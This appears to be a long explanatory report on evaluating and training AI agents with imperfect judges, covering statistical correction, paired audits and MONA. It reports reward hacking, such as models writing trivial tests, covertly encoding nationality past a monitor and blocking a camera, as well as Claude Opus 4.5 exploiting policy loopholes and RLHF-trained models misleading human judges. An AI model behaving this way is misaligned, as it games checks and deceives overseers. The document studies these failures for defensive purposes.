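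The judged gain was nearly right because two errors almost cancelled. The evaluator's imperfection shrank the difference between versions by (1 − 0.65) × 10 = 3.5 points, while the more convincing failures added 4.5 points. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the other error. When two versions are close in quality, there is little shrinkage to remove, so the correction mostly makes the estimate worse.

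### Twenty pairs of coding agents

To measure the problem in practice, Li compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most pairs were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Li chose the pairs before seeing any verdicts and used the benchmark's tests as the reference.

The difference between versions, as estimated from three judges' raw verdicts, was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. The correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. In 35% of the 60 combinations, the corrected rate was below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to the nearest possible value.

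Part of the increase in error comes from noise, because these judges had low Youden indices, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38. To isolate this effect, Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the version. The correction increased the average error about 1.7 times for the simulated judges and 5.2 times for the real ones. Changes in the error rates between versions, such as the judges' greater leniency towards stronger agents' failures, must therefore explain much of the rest.

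The size of the effect depends on the judge and the task. On AgentRewardBench, applying one agent's correction to another raised the average error only from 4.3 to 6.7 points. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged most of the coding runs before an outage stopped it, the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

Even without the correction, the judges' verdicts sometimes overstated the evidence for an improvement. The tests established an improvement in 9 of the 20 pairs and were inconclusive in the other 11. In 8 of the 60 combinations, the 95% interval calculated from a judge's verdicts showed an improvement that the tests could not establish. For example, one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its test score by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini judged the new version 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol judged it 9.6 points better, and both intervals excluded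 zero.

The new version scored higher on the tests in six of these eight cases, so they don't prove that the upgrades were worthless. The judges missed an established improvement only three times. They reached a different conclusion from the tests in 18% of combinations, compared with about 33% for simulated judges with the same accuracy and no dependence on the version. The simulated judges differed more often because shrinkage hid more real improvements. The danger is that a team releases a version with more confidence than the evidence supports.

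A good overall ranking doesn't rule this out either. All three judges ranked Li's 35 agents in roughly the same order as the tests did, but those agents' success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Comparing neighbouring versions is much harder, because half of the 20 pairs differed by less than five percentage points.

Fiedler recommends measuring the Youden index separately for each agent before sharing a correction between them. If the interval for the difference between the two indices excludes zero, the team should not share the correction. An interval that includes zero does not establish that sharing is safe, especially when the agents are close. But this check requires labels for the new version, and once the team has those, it can compare the two versions directly.

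### Labelling both versions on the same tasks

Li's remedy is a paired audit. The shop picks tasks at random, runs both versions on each and obtains a trusted label for every run. The average difference between the two versions' labels estimates the true gain, and the judge's errors don't affect this estimate.

Testing both versions on the same tasks makes the estimated gain more precise because some tasks are hard for any agent. Suppose the shop labels 80 tasks. The new version alone succeeds on 14, the old version alone succeeds on 6, and the two have the same result on the other 60. The estimated gain is 8/80, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±11 points. With a separate set of 80 tasks for each version and success rates of 60% and 70%, the interval would be about ±15 points.

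The judge can still help, because it can cheaply assess both versions on every task, including those that nobody labels. Prediction-powered inference uses these verdicts to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimated gain = labelled gain + w × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain on the labelled tasks)

Suppose the labelled gain is 10 points, and the judge's scores give a gain of 14 points on the labelled tasks but only 11 on all tasks. The labelled tasks probably happened to suit the new version, so the estimate should come down. With a weight w of 0.3, it becomes 10 + 0.3 × (11 − 14), or 9.1 points. If the judge overrates the new version, it does so on the labelled tasks as well as on the rest, so the subtraction removes that bias on average. This works only if the shop chose the labelled tasks at random.

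PPI++, a version of the method, sets the weight according to how informative the judge is. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves the labelled gain unchanged. With 80 labelled tasks from Li's coding data, the interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge. Using the judge with a fixed weight of 1 widened it to 19.8 points, while PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2, a reduction of only about 5%. On AgentRewardBench, the reduction was 13%.

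The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ affect the estimated gain, and on AgentRewardBench the judges were less accurate on those. Labelling more of the tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts did not help either. In the coding data, it produced an interval of 15.0 points, slightly wider than with no judge.

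### How many tasks to label

Li simulated audits of different sizes and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true difference, as measured by the tests or the experts. A sound interval should contain it about 95% of the time.

| Labelled tasks | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, judge only | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| 20 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 40 | not given | 93.3% |
| 80 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
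| 160 | 94.4% | 94.5% |

With 20 tasks, the interval misses the true difference about twice as often as it should, partly because the method has too little data to set the judge's weight. Li treats 40 tasks as a rough minimum and recommends the slightly wider intervals of Student's t-distribution for small samples.

An audit of 40 tasks can give an honest interval that is still too wide to settle anything. The number of tasks the shop needs depends mainly on the smallest gain that would change its decision. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain g at the usual 5% significance level, without a judge, the approximate number is

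tasks = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ. This was between 10% and 28% in Li's pairs, and the shop can estimate its own value from the first 40 tasks. If d is 25%, the formula gives these numbers:

| True gain | Tasks to label for both versions |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 40 |
| 10 points | about 190 |
| 5 points | about 780 |

For the five-point gain, Li calculates that a judge as informative as those on AgentRewardBench would reduce the number to about 613. With the weaker judges in the coding data, it would still be about 740.

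These numbers are for predicting performance on future tasks. If the shop only wants to know which version does better on a fixed set of 300 test tasks, Li's estimate for the five-point gain is 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with one. This is a narrower question, since customers will bring requests that aren't among the 300.

On the shop's test tasks, the database comparison can label the result, provided it has passed the trial runs described earlier. People are needed for questions such as whether the customer agreed first, and an audit of 190 tasks gives them 380 conversations to read. That may be worthwhile before a major release but not for every small change to the agent's instructions. For small changes, the shop can use the judge to decide which comparisons to audit. If it can't get enough labels to detect a five-point gain, it should treat the versions as tied and choose on cost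 or speed.

Labelled runs from old versions of the agent remain useful for monitoring the judge. A provider can update the judge's model without notice, and a team that regularly re-judges the same runs will see when the verdicts change. Li warns that this check cannot reveal new errors on a new agent's runs, because the old runs contain none of that agent's behaviour.

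## Good behaviour that the evaluator does not recognise

A paired audit can identify the better version of an agent only if the labellers can recognise success. Designers base their criteria on good behaviour they have already seen, and labellers judge from the same experience, so the evaluator passes runs that resemble that behaviour. A run that achieves the aim in a way the designers did not foresee may look quite different, and the evaluator then scores it as a failure. These false rejections fall mainly on agents that work in unexpected ways, some of which may be the better agents.

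Suppose a customer asks to return her steel bottle because the lid leaks. The policy lets the agent send spare parts for free, so it offers her a new lid instead. She accepts and keeps the bottle, which solves her problem and saves the shop most of a refund. But the evaluator checks the database for a return, so the run fails.

### Where these false rejections come from

The check in this example prescribes the means, although it looks like a check of the result. The customer wanted a bottle that doesn't leak, but the designer wrote a return into the expected database. The tests that rejected correct patches because a function had the wrong name have the same flaw.

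A judge could also reject the run because its reasoning is hard to follow. If the agent spends several steps in the parts catalogue before it mentions the lid, a judge who expects a return may think the agent has lost track of the task. The judge has to work out more without help when there is a longer gap between an odd step and its benefit.

Careful labelling would normally reveal both faults, but labellers can make the same mistake as the evaluator. If they assume that a return request should end in a return, they will mark the run as a failure and the evaluator will appear correct.

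### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to Farquhar and colleagues, its 37th move in the second game first looked like a blunder, and experts understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A panel that scored each move as AlphaGo played it would have given this one a low score.

The experts could change their minds because the rules of Go define winning exactly. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the move was good, since a player can win despite a mistake. But anyone can test the move by playing on from the same position many times, with that move and with others, and comparing how often each leads to a win. Farquhar and colleagues stress that this is a special feature of Go, where there is no gap between what the designer wants and what the reward measures. Customer service has no rule that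 defines good behaviour in this way.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the airline ticket

A case from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is much harder to settle. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, some customers want to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids. Under the benchmark, the correct response is to refuse. The model's system card, a technical report published with it in November 2025, describes two ways the model got round the ban. In one, it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. In the other, it used a rule that lets any passenger change cabin to upgrade the customer from basic economy, then changed the flights, which the policy allows in a higher cabin. The customer could then move back down.

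The evaluator failed these runs, and Anthropic's own documents describe them differently. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, calls the upgrade insightful and legitimate, and attributes the failure to a solution that nobody had anticipated. It adds that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The company's later guide to evaluating agents calls the upgrade a loophole, but also a better solution for the user. The system card, the least flattering of the three, describes a route to an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent, and a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Its account deserves more weight than the announcement's, because Anthropic sells the model and has a reason to present a failed test as creativity.

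Someone with the full trajectory could still argue either side. The written policy allowed each step of the upgrade, and the customer got the flights he needed and paid the difference in fare. But an airline presumably sells its cheapest tickets on the condition that passengers can't change them, and the agent removed that condition. The model's visible reasoning could have come from an agent that wants to help within the rules or from one that searches the rules for wording it can use. The model called one customer's situation "heartbreaking" after a death in the family, and it noted with some excitement that the upgrade would be within policy.

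The details of the run matter more than the agent's tone. If the customer stays in the higher cabin, the airline has sold a more expensive ticket that includes the right to change flights, and it is hard to see who has lost. If he moves back down and gets the difference refunded, he has a changed basic economy booking, which the ban forbids. An evaluator could reasonably pass the first run and fail the second.

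The airline's intention would settle the matter, but this airline exists only in a benchmark. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification, but this doesn't show how the earlier runs should have been graded. Anthropic now advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

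A real shop or airline can ask whoever is responsible for its policy whether the upgrade is acceptable. If it is, the check has to accept both the upgrade and a refusal. If it isn't, the policy should explicitly forbid it before anyone runs the test again. Until then, the team should report the disputed runs separately and give the score with and without them.

### How unrecognised successes reverse a ranking

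Consider two agents with 1,000 runs each and an evaluator that accepts 96% of conventional successes, 40% of unconventional successes and 20% of failures.

| | Agent A: runs | Agent A: passed | Agent B: runs | Agent B: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional successes | 500 | 480 | 600 | 576 |
| Unconventional successes | 200 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures | 300 | 60 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 656 |

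Agent A succeeds in 70% of its runs and agent B in 60%, but the evaluator scores A at 62.0% and B at 65.6%. The evaluator would have to accept 58% of the unconventional successes for the two agents to tie.

Good labels would reveal the problem, because they would show that the evaluator passes 560 of A's 700 successes, a recall of 80%, compared with 96% for B. But if the labellers recognise only the same 80 unconventional successes that the evaluator does, they count 580 successes. The evaluator passes 560 of those, so its recall on A appears to be 96.6%.

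The other 120 unconventional successes now count as failures that the evaluator rightly rejected. This lowers its apparent false acceptance rate on A from 20% to 60/420, or 14.3%. Its Youden index on A appears to be 0.82 but is really 0.60. On B the index is 0.76, so the evaluator appears more reliable on A, the agent it treats unfairly.

Statistical correction doesn't help, because applying the measured error rates to the judged scores only reproduces the labellers' success rates of 58% for A and 60% for B. A paired audit with these labels would also put B ahead, and labelling more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

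### How experts judge unfamiliar work

The 40% acceptance rate is invented, and no published study appears to have measured the real figure for agents. The nearest evidence comes from scientists judging each other's research. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals, all on hormone-related disease. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written it.

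To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal keywords from a standard medical list, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores rose with a little novelty, then dropped, mainly among the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which doesn't capture the initial rise, puts the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel.

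Reviewers disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others, so measuring how often they agreed would have missed the penalty for novelty, and averaging more reviewers' scores would not have removed it. There is also no evidence that closer specialists would have been fairer to new ideas. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, but both groups penalised novelty by about the same amount.

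The reviewers may still have been right, because nobody knows how good the proposals were and the experimenters could not assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues think that reviewers misread ideas outside the established framework, but they cannot rule out that very novel research turns out worse on average.

Novel research seems to fare better once it is finished. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. Manuscripts counted as more novel if their reference lists contained more unusual combinations of journals. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Most of this difference came from the editors, since the reviewers showed little preference either way.

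Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the contrast with grant competitions using a model by Gross and Bergstrom. Reviewers should be sceptical of a surprising idea at first, and researchers can overcome that scepticism with results in a finished paper but have none to show in a proposal. A judge who approves an agent's steps in advance is like a grant reviewer, while one who can open the final database is more like a journal reviewer. If the explanation is right, showing the judge the result should reduce the penalty for unusual methods.

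The two studies are only loosely comparable because they measured novelty differently and the journal data lacked many rejected manuscripts, including nearly half of those rejected by *Cell*. The comparison is still a useful warning against assuming that human judges always dislike novelty.

### Teaching judges to recognise new ideas

A chess study suggests that experts can learn to recognise ideas they had missed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. They searched its neural network for ideas behind its plans. They kept those that were more typical of its games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

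Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work, although the detour looks like a waste of time.

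| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the four players together found its moves in 24 of 51 puzzles, up from 13 of 52, but still missed more than half. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. There was no comparison group, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the first round may have taught the players to look for strange moves. The ideas were also unusually easy to learn, because the test with the weaker program had removed 97.6% of the candidates.

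Judging may be easier than the grandmasters' task, because a judge only has to recognise a good move, not find it. Several of the grandmasters' comments praised ideas they had failed to spot. But the lessons depended on a teacher known to be strong. A team that wants to train its judges on unusual runs first needs a way to check which of those runs succeeded.

### Remedies and their costs

When a criterion prescribes how the agent should solve a problem, the designer can often replace it with a limit. For the leaking lid, "process a return" could become "leave the customer with a working bottle or a refund, at a cost of no more than $54.04". The new criterion accepts the spare lid and other solutions that nobody has thought of yet. However, somebody has to judge whether the customer now has a working bottle, whereas a script could have checked for the return. Like a ban, a limit also misses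 harms that nobody foresaw.

Some prescribed steps, such as the identity check, should stay. When the aim is to prevent an outcome, Anthropic advises writing the policy precisely enough to close the loopholes. Banning every way to change a basic economy booking would close them, but it would also block customers who are happy to pay for a better ticket.

The shop can check how an evaluator treats unusual work by adding valid but unusual runs to the test set. To get them, it could ask several people to solve the same task without seeing the reference solution, confirm that their results are correct, and keep those that differ most from the reference. If the evaluator accepted 20 of 50 such runs, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate would be about 27% to 55%. The whole interval is below the 58% at which A and B tie, so even this small set would cast doubt on the ranking, provided the added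 runs resemble A's.

The set also needs runs that are just as odd but end in failure. Without them, an evaluator that accepts anything unusual would look ideal. Making and checking all these runs takes time and skill, and people can include only what they can imagine, so the evaluator may accept a smaller share of an agent's real unexpected successes than the test suggests. Adding confirmed successes from other agents can widen the range of behaviour tested.

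An agent can also explain an unusual step before the evaluator gives a verdict. Farquhar and colleagues mention this option for approval, but warn that it can make it easier for a single bad action to earn a high reward. Suppose explanations raise the evaluator's acceptance rate from 40% to 70% for unconventional successes and from 20% to 30% for failures. A would then score 71.0% and B 69.6%. The order is now right, but the gap is 1.4 points instead of ten, and the evaluator passes 50% more failures than before.

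The shop should therefore measure both acceptance rates with and without explanations. It should also ask for explanations that the judge can check, such as "The policy allows free spare parts, and the lid is listed as one", rather than "This was the best outcome for the customer". Checking such facts requires a judge with tools, which costs more per run.

The most direct remedy is to check the results of runs that the evaluator rejected for their behaviour. In the example, it rejected 380 of A's runs, of which 140 (37%) were successes, and 344 of B's, of which 24 (7%) were successes. If the shop checked 50 randomly chosen rejected runs from each agent, it would expect to find about 18 successes for A and 3 or 4 for B, a clear sign that the evaluator treats the two agents differently. Anthropic also recommends reading the trajectories of failed runs to see whether the agent made a real mistake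 or the evaluator rejected a valid solution.

Checking only the rejected runs biases the score upward, because every correction raises it. If the shop reversed all the false rejections but none of the false acceptances, A would score 76% and B 68%, both above their true rates. An accurate success rate also requires checking a sample of the passed runs. Reviewers need evidence of the result that doesn't depend on whether they like the method, or they will repeat the evaluator's mistake.

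If the shop can't review a large random sample, it can start with the most unusual runs. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving evaluators an objective measure of each proposal's novelty. For agents, the shop could count how often each run's combination of tool calls appears in its records and review the rarest first. This helps to find unconventional successes but not to estimate how common they are, and many of the rare combinations will be failures.

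### When rejecting the unfamiliar is prudent

All these remedies need some way to establish that an unusual run succeeded, and without one the case for accepting unfamiliar behaviour is much weaker. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when an agent scores highly with a strategy nobody understands, it may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the score is wrong. They argue that nobody can count on human overseers to notice such a strategy, let alone to tell which explanation is correct. Limiting an agent to plans its overseer understands would rule out harmful surprises, but probably also good ones such as Move 37.

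The right choice depends on the stakes. Suppose an unusual way of handling refunds saves the shop $5 of staff time if it is sound and loses $100 if it is not. Accepting it pays only when

probability that it is sound > loss / (loss + gain) = 100 / 105

or about 95%. Only 37% of A's rejected runs were successes, so a shop with no means of telling them apart would be right to reject them all, even though it would lose 140 good runs. If a mistake cost only $1, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%, and accepting them all would be the better choice. A shop can sometimes avoid the gamble by trying the plan on a copy of the database or by asking a person to approve it, which costs a delay.

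The score should separate blocked unfamiliar actions from failures, because blocking an action is not evidence that the agent would have failed. Anthropic recommends letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. If the judge gave that answer for 150 of A's 380 rejected runs and 20 of B's 344, A's judged success rate would be between 62.0% and 77.0%, and B's between 65.6% and 67.6%. B's range lies inside A's, so the shop could not yet tell which agent was better.

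## Using the evaluator's verdicts to train the agent

When the judge cannot assess a run, a team that only measures its agent can report the run as "Unknown", but a team that is training the agent must decide whether to reward the run or leave it out. If the team gives it no reward, the agent learns to avoid methods the judge doesn't recognise. If the team gives it full reward, the agent learns to make its work hard to follow. Leaving the run out avoids both effects, but then the agent learns nothing from it.

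Wrong verdicts do more harm when they are used for training, because training makes whatever earned the pass more common. Suppose 20 of the shop's 80 failed runs ended with the cheerful confirmation of success, and the evaluator passed 16 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 60. Now suppose training raises the number of cheerful endings among the 80 failures to 60, while the true success rate stays at 60%. If the evaluator passes each kind of failure at the same rate as before, it will pass about 49 of the 80. Its false acceptance rate rises from 25% to 62% and the judged success rate from 64% to 79%, although the agent succeeds no more often.

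### Training too hard on an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model predicts how highly people would score an answer. They let one large reward model stand in for human judges, and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed

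gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance.

A team that watches only the reward cannot see the peak, because the reward keeps rising after it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a post about the training method MONA, say that a good evaluation kept out of training may reveal the problem. The shop could train on its usual evaluator and regularly have people label a random sample of new runs. If the reward rises while the labelled success rate stays flat, further training is mostly teaching the agent to get higher scores from the evaluator.

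Human judges have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after standard training on human feedback, with a few minutes for each answer. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems. Error rates measured before training would therefore have greatly overstated how reliable the judges were afterwards.

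Developers have since made more use of rewards that code can compute, such as a reward for matching the known answer in mathematics or passing a test in programming. A confident tone doesn't affect these checks, but they also pass some bad work, and an agent can learn to exploit that.

### Rewarding each step

One response is to reward the steps as well as the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared rewarding the steps with rewarding only the final answer. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best method cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%.

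For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions and trained a reward model on them. The solutions this model picked from many candidates were correct for 78% of a set of difficult problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. They used the scores to choose between solutions and did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show how accurate step-level scores remain when a model learns to raise them.

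In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from results need not be much harder, statistically, than learning from steps. The number of examples required differs by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This raises doubt about whether step-level labels are worth collecting. The main condition, called coverage, is that the training data must include enough of the situations a good agent would encounter and the actions it would take. A shop whose records contain hardly any disputed refunds doesn't meet that condition for disputed refunds.

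The proof is also about how many labels a learner needs, and assumes that the labels reflect what the designer wants. It does not help a shop whose evaluator passes bad refunds, because training on more of the same wrong verdicts only reinforces the mistake.

Labelling steps doesn't solve that problem by itself either. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later in the run, so an agent can learn to accept a slightly lower score on one step if that step makes a later check easier to pass.

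### MONA: optimising one step at a time

MONA, which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, removes that link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards

while MONA maximises

r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. All the foresight comes from the overseer, because the training process never credits an action with a reward that arrives later.

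For example, suppose the refund agent writes a note of what the customer agreed to, then makes the refund. A judge scores the note, and a script rewards the refund if it matches the note. A vague note matches almost any refund, so it makes the script's reward easier to get.

| First action | Approval of the note | Expected reward for the refund | Total under ordinary training | Total for this step under MONA |
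|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a clear note | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Write a vague note | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Given the same scores, ordinary training favours the vague note and MONA favours the clear one. The judge only has to rate the clear note as more useful, without working out why an agent might write a vague one.

Farquhar and colleagues show the difference formally in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the objective counts. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step to the end of the run. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, because the objective for this action doesn't count later rewards.

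The agent is still rewarded for approval, so it still has an incentive to make an action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not prevent it. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps to get the high score, and no single step is enough. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacking is easier to catch, because one action gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the judge and less chance to reach situations that nobody understands.

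The argument depends on the size of a step. If one step were a whole afternoon of refunds, the agent could prepare and carry out a hack within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage. For the shop, that might be one message or one tool call.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests, which another copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code and received a reward for passing its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests,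 followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than it did under MONA but did worse on tests that the designers had kept back.

Filan (2025) questioned this result in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. If the first reward measures only correctness, trivial tests score as well as thorough ones, and MONA gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the model did not initially tend to write trivial tests. He also thought the judge slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone.

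Ordinary training used the same judge and still produced trivial tests, so the judge's preferences cannot explain the difference between the methods, though they may explain why MONA's tests were good. MONA is most convincing when the judge rates preparing a hack at least slightly below honest work.

The second experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent summarised each application and then decided from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at it. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

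Under ordinary training the agent scored well above that, while the monitor found almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application, and the agent's performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to pass information through a channel its monitor misses, but not that the penalty for mentioning nationality caused this. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the agent still conveyed it covertly. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

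The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the reward counts every box, so the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera. The designers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. The agent trained with MONA learned to push one box, while the agent trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

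The designers also used the grid to vary the training horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that training took into account. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a longer horizon also made the hack more common. A team with a poor judge must therefore choose between an agent that often fails and one that may learn to cheat.

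### Approval that depends on results

Training an agent to look only one step ahead is not enough if the approval already includes the later reward. In the loan application experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, then used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality, because summaries that swayed the frozen model earned more approval. It only had to influence a model that reacted predictably to tone, rather than coordinate with its own next step.

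This is why the overseer must not base approval on observed results. The rule excludes a popular way of saving on labels, in which software completes the run many times from each step and scores the step by how often the result is good. The possible sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe, are:

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
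| The overseer predicts whether the action will help the agent, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| A prediction market or a research team makes the prediction | It may foresee a high reward without noticing that the reward comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
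| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task for real | The same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments with language models. In a comment on their post, co-author Rohin Shah recommends relaxing the rule slightly for an agent that operates a computer, by showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He considers this safe and expects it to prevent many silly mistakes. In the refund task, the overseer could see that a search had opened the wrong order, but not whether the customer was satisfied at the end.

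### A reproduction with learned approval

In the grid, the approval came from a calculation that had the intended behaviour built in. A real team would have to learn approval from examples. Heath tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training. In those data, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

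Heath then replaced the calculated approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

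The training was also very short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. A more basic problem is that a classifier needs examples somebody has recognised as hacking in order to predict it, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise hacking.

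### Can a judge's foresight be hacked?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had doubted the value of short-sighted training as early as 2020. One of his arguments is mathematical. Take any approval function M and define a reward

R(*s*, *a*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ × (highest M available in the next situation)

where γ is the weight that ordinary training gives to the next step. The value of an action under ordinary training is its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. With this R, the subtracted term cancels and leaves M. The best policy is therefore the same whether a team trains on M one step at a time or on R over the whole run, which suggests that the short horizon adds no safety.

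The equivalence is correct, but a designer would get this R only by first collecting approval for every action. Designers who write a reward directly usually score results, and a small mistake in the scores can make an elaborate hack worthwhile. In practice, the methods differ in the mistakes people are likely to make when they write the scores.

Ngo's other argument is harder to answer. To approve an action, a judge has to predict where it will lead, and that prediction can be wrong. Filan retells Ngo's example of an agent writing a book. The judge reads the first paragraph, expects the book to sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. The agent then earns approval for the first step of a long, harmful plan, even though it is trained to look only one step ahead.

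Lindner accepts that the best-scoring policy under MONA could be harmful, but thinks training is unlikely to find it because, without credit from later rewards, each preparatory step would have to win approval on its own. Filan replied that such steps might win approval if the judge is good at predicting success but bad at seeing how it comes about. For example, the refund agent might propose a new complaints form that would reduce complaints only because it is hard to find. A judge who predicts the drop but misses its cause may approve the form. A judge who sees the cause will reject it, and one who predicts no drop has no special reason to approve it.

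Lindner expects this combination to be rare in a person who thinks a plan through, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it, because traders only need to predict the score. The shop can reduce the risk by asking the judge to explain how an action will help, and withholding approval if the only explanation is that some number will improve.

MONA also can't guarantee what kind of agent training produces. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might acquire long-term goals for other reasons and choose a single action that commits it to them. MONA removes one incentive for such behaviour, but other incentives or accidents of training may remain.

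### What the safety costs

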